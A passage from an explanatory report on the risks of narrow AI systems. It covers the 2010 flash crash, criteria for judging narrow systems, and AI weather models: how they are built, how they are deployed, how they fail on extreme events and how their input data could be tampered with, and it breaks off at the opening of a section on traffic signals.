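An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover. By 3:08 p.m. it was nearly back to its earlier level. The Dow's total fall of 9.16% was too small to trigger a separate rule that halts the whole stock market.

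In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) says there was "no one culprit" and points out that bad economic news from Europe had already made the markets nervous. The crash also doesn't seem to have required any program to break down. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest firms traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. The fund's program also followed its instructions, but those instructions ignored the price, which is a good example of a specification error.

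People still dispute how much the fund's program contributed. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argues that the program never placed orders that would trade immediately, which would make it a less likely cause of the fall. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. The regulators based part of their account on an early version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, so neither independently confirms the other. Still, none of these accounts involves a program with general intelligence or an aim beyond trading.

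### Four questions to ask of any narrow system

The molecule generator and the selling program were both narrow, but they were dangerous for different reasons. Four questions help to compare systems like these:

1. How much harm does the system's domain allow? If someone reverses the objective of a chess program, the result is a program that tries to lose at chess. When Urbina's team reversed the objective of a molecule generator, the result was a list of possible poisons. The programs could be equally narrow and equally skilled, so the difference comes from what a person could do with the output.

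2. How much authority does it have? The molecule generator had almost none. It produced a list, and a person would have had to make the chemicals and use them. An accident was therefore unlikely, and anyone who wanted to misuse the program would have had to do most of the work. If someone connected the same program to an automated laboratory, its output could become a physical substance before a chemist had looked at it.

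3. How fast do its errors act compared with human correction? The fund's program ran for 13 minutes before the pause. Somebody could have switched it off in that time, but they would first have had to work out that it was contributing to the fall, and the steepest part of the fall in shares took only five minutes. The pause worked because it was automatic. An off-switch is much less useful if the damage is over before anyone knows to press it.

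4. How many places share the same fault? Before the crash, many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share if its price falls below a chosen level. One such order does little harm. But when a large number of them respond to the same fall, their sales push the price down further. On 6 May they contributed to the extreme prices, which affected more than 300 different shares and funds. Testing a single order by itself would not have revealed the problem.

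A system can look safer on some of these questions than on others. A weather model, for example, may have little authority even though many countries share its errors.

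## What does an AI weather model compute, and who acts on its forecasts?

An AI weather model takes an estimate of the present weather, calculates the weather a few hours later, and repeats the calculation until the forecast covers ten or fifteen days. The result is a very large table of numbers. Turning those numbers into a hurricane warning is a separate job, which weather services still give to people.

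### From observations to a starting point

Satellites, airports, ships and buoys measure the weather all the time, but they cover the globe unevenly. Weather stations are dense in Europe but sparse in the Andes and the Himalayas. A forecast model needs a value at every point on its grid, so weather centres first merge the observations into a complete estimate of the atmosphere, called an analysis.

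The estimate of the atmosphere's current state, called the analysis, usually relies heavily on a physics-based model, which computes the future atmosphere from equations of motion and heat. The weather centre corrects the model's most recent short forecast towards the new measurements. If the forecast gave 12°C for a town and a reliable thermometer there reads 14°C, the centre might use 13.5°C in the analysis and raise the values for nearby places slightly.

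Most AI weather models are trained on analyses and start their forecasts from them, so they inherit any bias in the analyses, as Rasp, Babenko and colleagues point out in *WeatherNext 3* (2026). The latest available analysis is also always between 6 and 12 hours old, because global centres produce one only every six hours and need time to gather and process the observations.

### One forecast with GraphCast

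GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, is a useful example because its design is fairly simple and later models share much of it. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues describe it in *GraphCast* (2022).

The model's grid has 721 rows and 1,440 columns, which makes 1,038,240 points, spaced about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point has 5 numbers for conditions near the surface, such as temperature and rainfall, and 6 numbers for the air at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. That comes to 227 numbers per point, or about 236 million for the whole globe.

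To forecast the weather at 6 p.m., GraphCast takes in the weather at 6 a.m. and noon. The first part of the network condenses the grid onto a coarser mesh of 40,962 points. Sixteen layers then pass information between neighbouring and distant mesh points, so a storm in one place can affect the forecast elsewhere. The last part converts the result back to the full grid as a predicted change from noon, and adding that change to the noon values gives the 6 p.m. forecast.

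GraphCast then uses the noon values and its own 6 p.m. forecast to calculate the weather at midnight. Forty of these six-hour steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes under a minute on one of Google's AI chips. The best single physics-based forecast at the time, produced by the intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), took about an hour on a supercomputer.

GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Its developers trained it on ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2017, scoring it by the average squared difference between forecast and recorded values. They scored single steps at first and runs of 12 steps, or three days, by the end, so that the score included errors that build up over time.

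When Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast on years after those it was trained on, it beat ECMWF's forecast on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time. It did worst in the stratosphere, which counted least in the training score.

Minimising squared error also favours forecasts that average the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and the town it hits will get winds of 40 metres per second while the other gets 10. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 25 for both towns, although neither will get that wind. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast's forecasts became blurrier further ahead.

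### Many forecasts instead of one

Newer models avoid this blurring by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same period whose spread shows how uncertain the prediction is. In the example, about half the forecasts should put the storm over each town.

GenCast, which Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues introduced in *GenCast* (2023), produces an ensemble of forecasts by diffusion, a method that image generators also use. During training, the developers add random noise to real weather data and train the network to remove it. To make a forecast, GenCast starts with pure noise and refines it in stages, guided by the two previous states of the atmosphere, until it has a plausible state 12 hours later. Repeating this process 30 times produces a 15-day forecast. Starting again with different noise produces another member of the ensemble.

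Price and colleagues found that GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 measures. But each 15-day forecast took about eight minutes, because the network has to run several times for every step.

WeatherNext 2, which Google put into operation in October 2025, needs only one network run per forecast step. Alet, Price and colleagues describe the method in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025). The model draws 32 random numbers that slightly alter calculations throughout the network, so a different draw gives a different forecast. The forecasts come from four separately trained networks, each with about 180 million parameters, because any one of them might have learned something wrong. A 15-day forecast takes just under a minute.

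The training score is the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how well a set of forecasts matches what happened. In training, the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and the score compares them with the recorded value, y:

score = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

A lower score is better. The first part raises the score the further the forecasts are from the recorded value, and the second lowers it the more the forecasts differ from each other.

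In one of the two towns, the wind will be either 40 or 10. A network that always forecasts 25 scores 15 either way. Suppose instead that each of its two forecasts is equally likely to be 40 or 10. If both are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time, the score is 30. If at least one is right, the score is 0. The average is 7.5, so training favours a network that forecasts both possible winds over one that always forecasts their average.

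This score is calculated separately for each place, so it wouldn't directly penalise a forecast that put the storm over both towns at once. But the same 32 random numbers affect the forecast everywhere, which encourages the network to produce weather that fits together across the globe. Alet and colleagues found that its forecasts fit together better than GenCast's in most of the cases they examined.

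WeatherNext 3 succeeded this model in September 2026. It uses the same general method but also takes in raw satellite images, so it can start a new 15-day ensemble of 64 forecasts every hour. It still needs a physics-based system to get started. At 14:00, for example, the latest analysis is from 06:00, so the system uses a two-hour physics-based forecast to bring it up to 08:00. Satellite images cover 08:00 to 13:00.

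### What the model can't do

WeatherNext 3 handles more kinds of data than its predecessors, so it is a fair example for judging how limited these models are. According to Rasp and colleagues, it takes in atmospheric values, satellite images, the time of day and year, incoming sunlight, terrain height, and a map of land and sea. It produces mostly the same kinds of values, along with rainfall, sunlight at the ground, and the position, strength and size of tropical cyclones.

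The model's inputs and outputs contain no language, so nobody can instruct it in words, and it can't write a message to anyone. They also don't describe the model's operators. Each step of a forecast uses only a short stretch of recent weather. The network keeps no record of a forecast after it ends, and it would keep no record of an operator stopping one.

The network's weights, or parameters, also stay the same while it is in use. The developers trained the operational version of WeatherNext 3 on data up to 30 June 2026, and making forecasts in September did not change what it had learned. The network doesn't store the changes that the random numbers make to its calculations.

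AI weather models learn from previous forecast errors only when developers retrain them. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) quotes the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry as saying that neural networks "learn from previous forecast errors", which can give the impression that they do so without retraining.

Some of these limits come from how the developers built or trained the network, while others depend on how people use it:

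| Limit | Where it comes from | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in and returns only weather and related physical data | Architecture | New input and output layers, then more training |
| Keeps nothing from one forecast to the next | Architecture | A memory that carries over between forecasts |
| Has no model of people | Inputs and training data | Training on data about people |
| Does not learn while in use | Deployment choice | Software that retrains it on each day's weather |
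| Does not operate equipment | Deployment choice | Software that passes its forecasts to the equipment |
| Does not issue official warnings | Deployment choice | An agency that sends out warnings automatically |

AI weather models are narrow because of the data, inputs and outputs their developers chose. Someone would have to rebuild and retrain a model to change these. The general type of network doesn't make the models narrow. GenCast, for example, combines diffusion with a transformer, the design behind most language models.

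Deployment choices are much easier to change, and the developer doesn't always make them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind released the weights of WeatherNext 2 and a related cyclone model for anyone to use. An electricity company could connect the wind forecasts directly to the software that runs its grid, or combine the model with a language model, without asking Google.

### Forecasts at ECMWF and NOAA

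On 25 February 2025, ECMWF (2025) put its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation alongside its physics-based model. It reported that the AIFS did better than leading physics-based models on many measures, with gains of up to 20%, and used about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast. That comparison doesn't include the energy used to produce the analysis.

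The AIFS has little direct authority because ECMWF supplies forecasts to national weather services, which issue warnings to the public. A forecaster in Spain, for example, can compare the AIFS with other models before deciding whether to warn of floods.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which includes the National Weather Service, introduced three AI systems on 17 December 2025. The first, the AIGFS, produces a single forecast. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) call it an emulator of NOAA's physics-based Global Forecast System in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*. They made it by fine-tuning a Google model, which means training it further on new data.

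The AIGFS uses up to 99.7% less computing than the physics-based system, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). The AIGFS produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, according to *NOAA Deploys AI Weather Models, Including First Hybrid Ensemble*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

The AIGEFS is an ensemble that grew out of a NOAA project. The agency fine-tuned GraphCast's original weights on its own recent analyses and saved several versions of the result to form 31 members. GraphCast is no longer Google's leading model, but some of what it learned is still in use. According to Particle.news, the AIGEFS needs about 9% of the computing that NOAA's physics-based ensemble does. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that, in early results, the AI ensemble's forecasts stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours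 longer than those of the physics-based ensemble.

NOAA's third system, the Hybrid-GEFS, combines the AI and physics-based ensembles into one set of 62 forecasts. In initial testing it consistently did better than either ensemble alone. This suggests that the two kinds of model make partly different errors, and it is a practical reason to keep running the physics-based ensemble even though it takes more computing power.

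NOAA describes the output of these models as "guidance" for forecasters. At the National Weather Service, forecasters decide whether that guidance justifies a warning.

### The National Hurricane Center

The National Hurricane Center, also part of NOAA, uses AI forecasts when lives are at stake. Its operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP that the centre began using AI models in operations in late June 2025 (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026). In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which blend several models' forecasts of a storm's path and intensity.

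Google DeepMind and its partners published results for their AI cyclone forecasting model in *Nature* in August 2026. They trained the model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms, then tested it on cyclones from 2023 and 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that, on average, it could forecast track, intensity and wind structure more than a day further ahead than other leading models at the same accuracy. Its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

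In 2025, the model also helped the Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica, according to Google DeepMind. The centre used that forecast to issue an advance warning.

The Hurricane Center was a partner in the research, so the paper is not an outside test, but anyone can check a track forecast against where the storm went. Brian McNoldy, a climate scientist at the University of Miami, made a preliminary comparison of forecasts for 13 Atlantic storms in 2025. Jacobs reports that the DeepMind model's position five days ahead was off by an average of 165 nautical miles (about 306 kilometres), compared with 360 nautical miles for NOAA's physics-based Global Forecast System. McNoldy's comparison left out ECMWF's physics-based model, which has usually been a much stronger competitor.

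The DeepMind model also beat the Hurricane Center's official forecasts in McNoldy's comparison. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that it was ahead of the official track forecasts again in the first part of the 2026 season. His figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre and a co-author of the *Nature* paper.

If these figures hold up, the model's track was more accurate on average than the official forecast. That weakens one argument for keeping people involved, but the specialists do more than predict a track.

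Brown says that individual models can "wildly flip" their forecasts from one run to the next, so specialists have to judge which ones best fit a particular storm and how to blend them. A model's good average accuracy over a season doesn't show whether today's run is a bad one. Specialists also use live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure.

Forecasts of cyclone intensity also call for care. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, write that AI weather models have persistently underestimated how strong cyclones are. The DeepMind model seems to have overcome much of this problem, but its developers don't fully understand how it does so on a grid as coarse as 28 kilometres. That could make it harder for forecasters to predict which storms the model will forecast poorly, and the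 same concern applies to record-breaking weather of any kind.

Ensembles show the specialists a range of possible outcomes for the same storm. In 2025 the DeepMind system produced 50 forecasts at a time for each cyclone, and in 2026 it produced 1,000. If a storm has a 1-in-200 chance of suddenly turning towards a city, and the model gets that chance exactly right, there is about a 78% probability that none of 50 forecasts will show the turn. With 1,000 forecasts, about five should show it.

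Somebody has to decide what to do about those five. Price and colleagues describe a simple rule, which is to prepare whenever the probability of the event is greater than the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would prevent. If relief supplies for a heatwave cost one-twentieth of the harm they would prevent, a 6% chance of the heatwave justifies sending them, but it wouldn't if they cost one-fifth. The weather model supplies the probability, but people have to supply the figures for costs and losses.

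### Forecasts that skip the forecaster

Ordinary forecasts often reach the public without this kind of review. Since 3 September 2026, WeatherNext 3 has supplied forecasts to Google Search, Google Maps and the Gemini app. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) refers readers to their national weather service for official forecasts and warnings. But someone who decides to go sailing after checking the forecast on a phone may be relying on model output that no meteorologist has checked.

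## How can an AI weather model do harm?

A weather forecast does harm through the decisions people base on it. If a model underestimates a hurricane and nobody corrects the forecast, the weather service may warn of a moderate storm, and families who would have fled a severe one may stay home. If a model predicts a disaster that never arrives, a city may close its schools and pay for an evacuation it didn't need. Some residents may then ignore the next warning.

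Both errors are accidents, and physics-based models make them too. AI models add to the risk if they make these errors more often, or make them where forecasters are less likely to notice. The main worry is distribution shift, specifically weather more extreme than anything in the training data, because people most need warnings of such weather.

### A model that never saw a strong cyclone

The most direct way to test this worry is to leave extreme weather out of a model's training data and then check how well it forecasts such weather. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with tropical cyclones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, which defines a gray swan as an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

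The researchers used FourCastNet, an AI weather model from NVIDIA that takes relatively little computing power to train. The full training data covered 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. The pressure at the centre of a cyclone falls as the storm strengthens, so this removed roughly all the storms in Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale.

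Removing the strong storms also removed a quarter of the data, which might have weakened the model by itself. The team therefore trained a control version that lost a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, then tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour (about 140 km/h) in 24 hours in 2023. The versions trained on strong storms predicted this rapid strengthening, though about a day late, and nearly all their forecasts reached Category 5. The version trained without strong storms always predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover to about Category 3.

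With the other storms, too, when a forecast began after the cyclone had already become stronger than anything in the reduced training data, the model predicted that it would weaken.

A weather service that checked only the ordinary scores would have missed this problem. The full, control and reduced versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones. The reduced version also predicted the tracks of the strongest cyclones about as well as the full one.

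The reduced data still contained plenty of deep low-pressure storms from outside the tropics, but they didn't help. Those storms form differently and have a different relationship between wind and pressure.

Removing strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data harmed the forecasts much less. A version trained without strong storms in the western Pacific still predicted that cyclones there would intensify, often to Category 5. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as the full version. A version trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did fairly well in that ocean. The model had apparently learned from similar storms elsewhere.

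Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old model on one kind of weather. They expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in the same basic way, but they did not test any of them. According to Hassanzadeh, quoted in Smart Cities Dive (2026), AI weather models have difficulty producing events that are absent from their training data, which covers only about 40 years of weather.

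### Thousands of broken records

The cyclone experiment created an artificial gap in the training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested existing models on real record-breaking weather. It compared GraphCast and two Chinese AI models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast.

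Conditions in 2020 counted as a record if they were hotter, colder or windier than any at the same grid point in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The grid covered the world's land outside Antarctica. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One large heatwave can account for many of these, since it breaks records at neighbouring points and on successive days.

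Over all of 2020, the AI models mostly beat the physics-based model, as they had in earlier tests. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the physics-based model had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and smaller beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme the records would be. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues write that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. A physics-based model has no such cap, because its equations also apply to temperatures never recorded before.

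Scoring forecasts only on days when a record was broken can be misleading, because a model that predicted a record every day would look excellent. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored the cases in which the forecasts had predicted a record, and the physics-based model still did better.

Sebastian Engelke and his co-authors conclude that AI models need more testing before anyone relies on them alone for early warnings. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Engelke says that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

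### Why a single forecast can miss a record it should expect

All the AI models in that study produce a single forecast, and training on squared error pulls that forecast towards an average of the possible outcomes. The average can be less extreme than a possible record, so the forecast can miss the record even when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

Suppose a town's record temperature is 40°C. Three days ahead, there is a 70% chance that cloud will keep the temperature to 36°C and a 30% chance that clear skies will let it reach 44°C. The average is:

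0.7 × 36 + 0.3 × 44 = 38.4°C

A forecast of 38.4°C has an expected squared error of about 13.4, compared with 19.2 for a forecast of 36°C and 44.8 for 44°C. Training therefore favours 38.4°C, which is below the town's record and won't be the actual temperature.

In the same situation, a good ensemble would show 44°C in about 15 of its 50 forecasts, so the forecaster would see a 30% chance of breaking the record.

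On days that reach 44°C, the single forecast is always 5.6 degrees too low. If the hotter outcome were 46°C instead, the average would be 39°C and the forecast would be 7 degrees too low on the hotter days. The error grows with the margin by which the temperature breaks the record, as it did for the real AI models, even though this imaginary model has no difficulty with unfamiliar weather.

Two groups objected in October 2026 that a fair test should compare ensembles with ensembles: Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, and Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, in *Beyond the record*.

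The objection explains well why the AI forecasts were too mild, but it explains less well why the physics-based model did better. A single physics-based forecast follows one possible course of the weather instead of averaging them. If it landed on 36°C or 44°C by chance, it would be 8 degrees too low on 70% of the days that reached 44°C. Its average squared error on those days would be 44.8, compared with about 31.4 for the forecast of 38.4°C.

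So if the physics-based forecast does better than the average on record-breaking days, either it contains some information about which outcome is coming or the scoring favours it. Averaging should also matter least in the first few days, when the possible outcomes have not yet diverged much, yet that is when the physics-based model had its largest advantage.

The scoring seems to be part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues mainly compared the AI forecasts with ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and the physics-based forecasts with ECMWF's daily operational analyses. This is common practice, because each model is based on a slightly different picture of the weather. They also ran a test that used the operational analyses for both, and the physics-based model did better in that test too.

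Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than the physics-based model when every model was scored against ERA5, but larger errors when every model was scored against the operational analyses. For observed wind records, the physics-based model had smaller errors whichever reference they used. The finding about wind is therefore more secure than the one about temperature.

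### How ensembles did on the records of 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on predicting heat over land in 2022.

Between 39% and 45% of the heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was higher than every physics-based forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles had shown a real chance of such a high temperature.

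Weather services can correct much of this problem. The forecasts in a physics-based ensemble tend to be too similar near the ground, so many services adjust them statistically. After a simple adjustment, the physics-based ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of the records, about the same as WeatherNext 2.

However, the adjusted ensemble raised too many false alarms. Three days ahead, records occurred only 72% as often as it predicted, compared with 97% for WeatherNext 2. On a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, the adjusted forecasts of records were 14% better than the unadjusted physics-based ones, and WeatherNext 2's were 24% better.

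Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in the same year. Their main score combines the forecast probability of a record with how extreme the record was forecast to be. The table shows how much better or worse the AI ensembles scored than the physics-based one.

| Type of record | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18% to 34% better | 2% to 10% better |
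| Cold | 34% to 41% better | 9% to 17% better |
| Wind | Three models 16% to 19% better, one 29% worse | Three models still better, one still worse |

The model that did badly on wind was GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, so its result may not apply to the full model.

They also examined weather that went well beyond the old records, measuring the margin in units of the usual year-to-year variation in each place's monthly extremes. For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage grew with the margin. In forecasts made ten days ahead of wind two units beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and another AI model scored about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble.

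A weather model can score better by predicting more of the records that occur or by raising fewer false alarms, and the difference matters to a warning service. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in forecasting heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record was broken. When records were broken, its forecasts were about 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's by a related measure. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, because people are more likely to trust a service that rarely raises them. But this result doesn't show that WeatherNext 2 was better at predicting the heat records that occurred.

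Cold was different. For the most extreme cold records two days ahead, all four AI ensembles did better on the records that actually happened.

### What these comparisons leave open

Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records in 2022, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted the most extreme ones that year about eight times as often as they occurred. Differences in grid size and in how the studies defined a record may explain some of the disagreement, but the studies also relied mainly on different reference data.

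The choice of reference data greatly affects how the models compare. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analyses, but only 317,268 appeared in both. With ERA5 as the reference, WeatherNext 2 and operational GenCast lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble did better on some measures.

Van Velthoven and colleagues mostly used ERA5. Three of their four AI models were trained on ERA5 and also started their forecasts from it. The researchers acknowledge that this may have put the physics-based ensemble at a disadvantage and could explain part of the AI models' growing lead on extreme heat.

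Thermometer readings provide a more independent check. At 5,778 weather stations, the two AI ensembles that Wessel and colleagues tested missed 50% to 52% of heat records entirely, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI ensembles' advantage was much smaller than in the main comparison. Station records are a harder test for any global model because a station can be hotter than the average for the grid square around it.

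Both studies cover a single year. The most extreme heat category in Van Velthoven and colleagues contains 28 cases, some of which may come from the same heatwave. Physics World reports that the original study's researchers are now testing ensemble models too.

Some of these records may also have had precedents from the same place in the model's training data. Wessel and colleagues counted anything above the 1979–2017 maximum as a record, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts seems to have been trained on data up to 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records up to 2021.

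Even a local record may not be new to a model trained on weather from the whole world. A temperature that London has never reached can be ordinary in Seville. FourCastNet could forecast strong cyclones in one ocean when its training data included them only from another, but it failed when the data included none.

The studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. AI ensembles can forecast many local heat and cold records at least as well as a leading physics-based ensemble, which is strong evidence against the claim that AI models always fail beyond the historical record. But this does not show how they would handle a kind of event that has no precedent anywhere. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out failure on such events, and suggest more experiments that remove extreme events from the training data.

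### The right coast, but too weak a storm

Cyclone forecasts can be wrong about a storm's path or its strength, and recent AI models predict the path much better than the strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared the model behind WeatherNext 2 with GenCast and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on cyclones from 2025. WeatherNext 2's model predicted the location better than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score.

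Both AI models tended to underestimate the strongest winds for much of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

The training data may be partly responsible. Both models first learned from ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, and their developers then fine-tuned them on operational analyses with stronger winds. The models' storms still look more like those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't prove that ERA5 caused the problem.

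A forecast that underestimates a hurricane's winds could do harm even if it predicts the track perfectly. A mayor who expects a moderate hurricane might open shelters but not order the evacuation they would order for a severe one. Forecasters can allow for the error if they know that a model's winds are too weak. Google's separate cyclone model seems to have much less of this problem.

AI models can also mispredict a storm's track. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024, but did poorly on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A storm can differ from most of the training data without being exceptionally strong. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite a comparison called TCBench, in which a physics-based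 ensemble from the US predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles it covered.

### Tampered observations

Someone could also misuse a model by making its forecast wrong on purpose. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) studied whether an attacker could do this to GenCast by slightly changing the weather data it starts from.

The attack requires a lot of access. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model, which is realistic because developers have published many AI weather models. They also need a way to change the measurements the forecast uses. The researchers suggest that someone might break into a satellite or the ground station that controls it, or interfere with its transmissions. A government could also alter the data from its own satellites to harm another country.

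With that access, the researchers could change less than 0.1% of the measurements, less data than a single polar-orbiting satellite provides, and make GenCast predict extreme heat, wind or rain that was not coming. They could also hide real disasters. In one test, they changed the forecast for Hurricane Katrina in 2005 so that the storm appeared to miss New Orleans.

The changes are hard to detect because they are no larger than ordinary errors in weather measurements. Even under ideal conditions for the defender, attempts to detect them succeeded less than 3.1% of the time. The researchers say nobody has yet built a weather model with proven resistance to this kind of attack. They recommend delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless their data sources can be fully trusted.

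This was a computer experiment, and a real attack would be harder. Imgrund and colleagues assumed that the attacker could change the analysis itself. Someone who controlled one satellite would have to get false data through the process that combines the satellite's measurements with those from many other sources. The researchers allowed for this by keeping the changes small, but the process would still be an obstacle.

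The attack is also designed for a particular model. If GenCast showed a hurricane missing New Orleans while a physics-based model showed a direct hit, a forecaster would have good reason to investigate. The false data might mislead both models, but the attacker couldn't count on that. Forecasters could also check the predictions against live aircraft measurements of the storm.

The recommendation to delay is therefore most persuasive for a service that would base its warnings on one AI model without checking it against anything else. NOAA, which introduced its AI systems eight months after the paper appeared, can do such checks.

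### Losing the means to catch an error

Comparing forecasts is useful only if there is something reliable to compare them with. AI weather models are cheap to run partly because other people pay for the satellites and physics-based analyses the models depend on.

Satellites provide about 90% of the data that goes into an analysis. According to Imgrund and colleagues, US agencies operate 49 of the nearly 100 satellites that contribute, European agencies 14 and Chinese agencies 3. If the United States stopped running many of its satellites or sharing their data, forecasts around the world could get worse, including AI forecasts in countries that had made no cuts.

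Losing observations also makes forecast errors harder to find. If a country closes the only weather stations in a remote valley, forecasts for the valley may become less accurate, and the country will no longer have the temperature and rainfall readings to check them against.

Wessel and colleagues note that the first models that forecast directly from observations are now appearing and may eventually reduce the need for physics-based analyses. But most AI models learn from ERA5, which also comes from a physics-based system.

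A government could stop running its expensive physics-based forecasts and keep only the part of the system that produces analyses. This would save money immediately, and the AI forecasts would be just as good the next day, but forecasters would no longer have independent forecasts to compare them with.

If two models each miss 10% of dangerous storms and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous storms will be missed by both. But if each model misses 60% of the storms that the other misses, 6% will be missed by both, so the second model provides much less protection.

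AI weather models seem to share their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events, possibly because they learned from the same data. If a weather service replaced its physics-based model with a second AI model, it would still have two forecasts for every storm, but both might often be wrong at the same time.

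The problem is worse if many weather services use the same model. If ten neighbouring countries relied on WeatherNext 2 and it underestimated a cyclone, all ten might issue warnings that were too weak. Forecasters wouldn't catch the error by checking with a neighbouring country, because its forecast would have the same error.

An AI model may also give no sign that it is failing, as with the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues recommend looking for early signs that an AI model has gone wrong. Weather services can already check for one such sign, a large difference between the AI forecast and a physics-based one.

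Zhang and colleagues say it is "vital" to keep funding and running both kinds of model. NOAA does this now, but the protection will last only as long as the agency keeps paying for both.

Physics-based models could also help fix AI models' weaknesses. They can simulate storms and heatwaves more extreme than any on record, and developers can add these simulations to an AI model's training data. Zhang and colleagues report that FourCastNet's cyclone forecasts improve substantially when its training data include strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues propose using AI forecasts, which need little computing power, to identify which simulations are heading towards a rare event, so that developers can focus the physics-based model on those. They warn that AI-generated extremes would be a poor substitute for physics-based simulations, because no one has yet shown that generative models can produce realistic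 events beyond those in their training data.

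## What do AI traffic systems decide, and what can override them?

Traffic signal controllers have more direct authority than weather models because nobody approves each light change. Older and simpler equipment around the software limits what the lights can show. In air traffic control, software has much less authority because a person still gives pilots their instructions.

### How a junction works

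Traffic engineers group the movements at a junction into phases. One phase might cover traffic going straight ahead on the main road, and another traffic turning off it. The US Federal Highway Administration divides a phase into a green, a yellow and a red clearance interval. During red clearance, which usually lasts a second or two, the light is red for the phase that just ended and conflicting traffic doesn't have a green yet. The National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual* explains that the yellow and the red clearance let vehicles leave the junction before conflicting traffic starts to move.

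The detectors at a junction are often loops of wire under the road surface. A vehicle at a red light triggers a "call", or request for a green light. Pedestrians can make a call by pressing a button.

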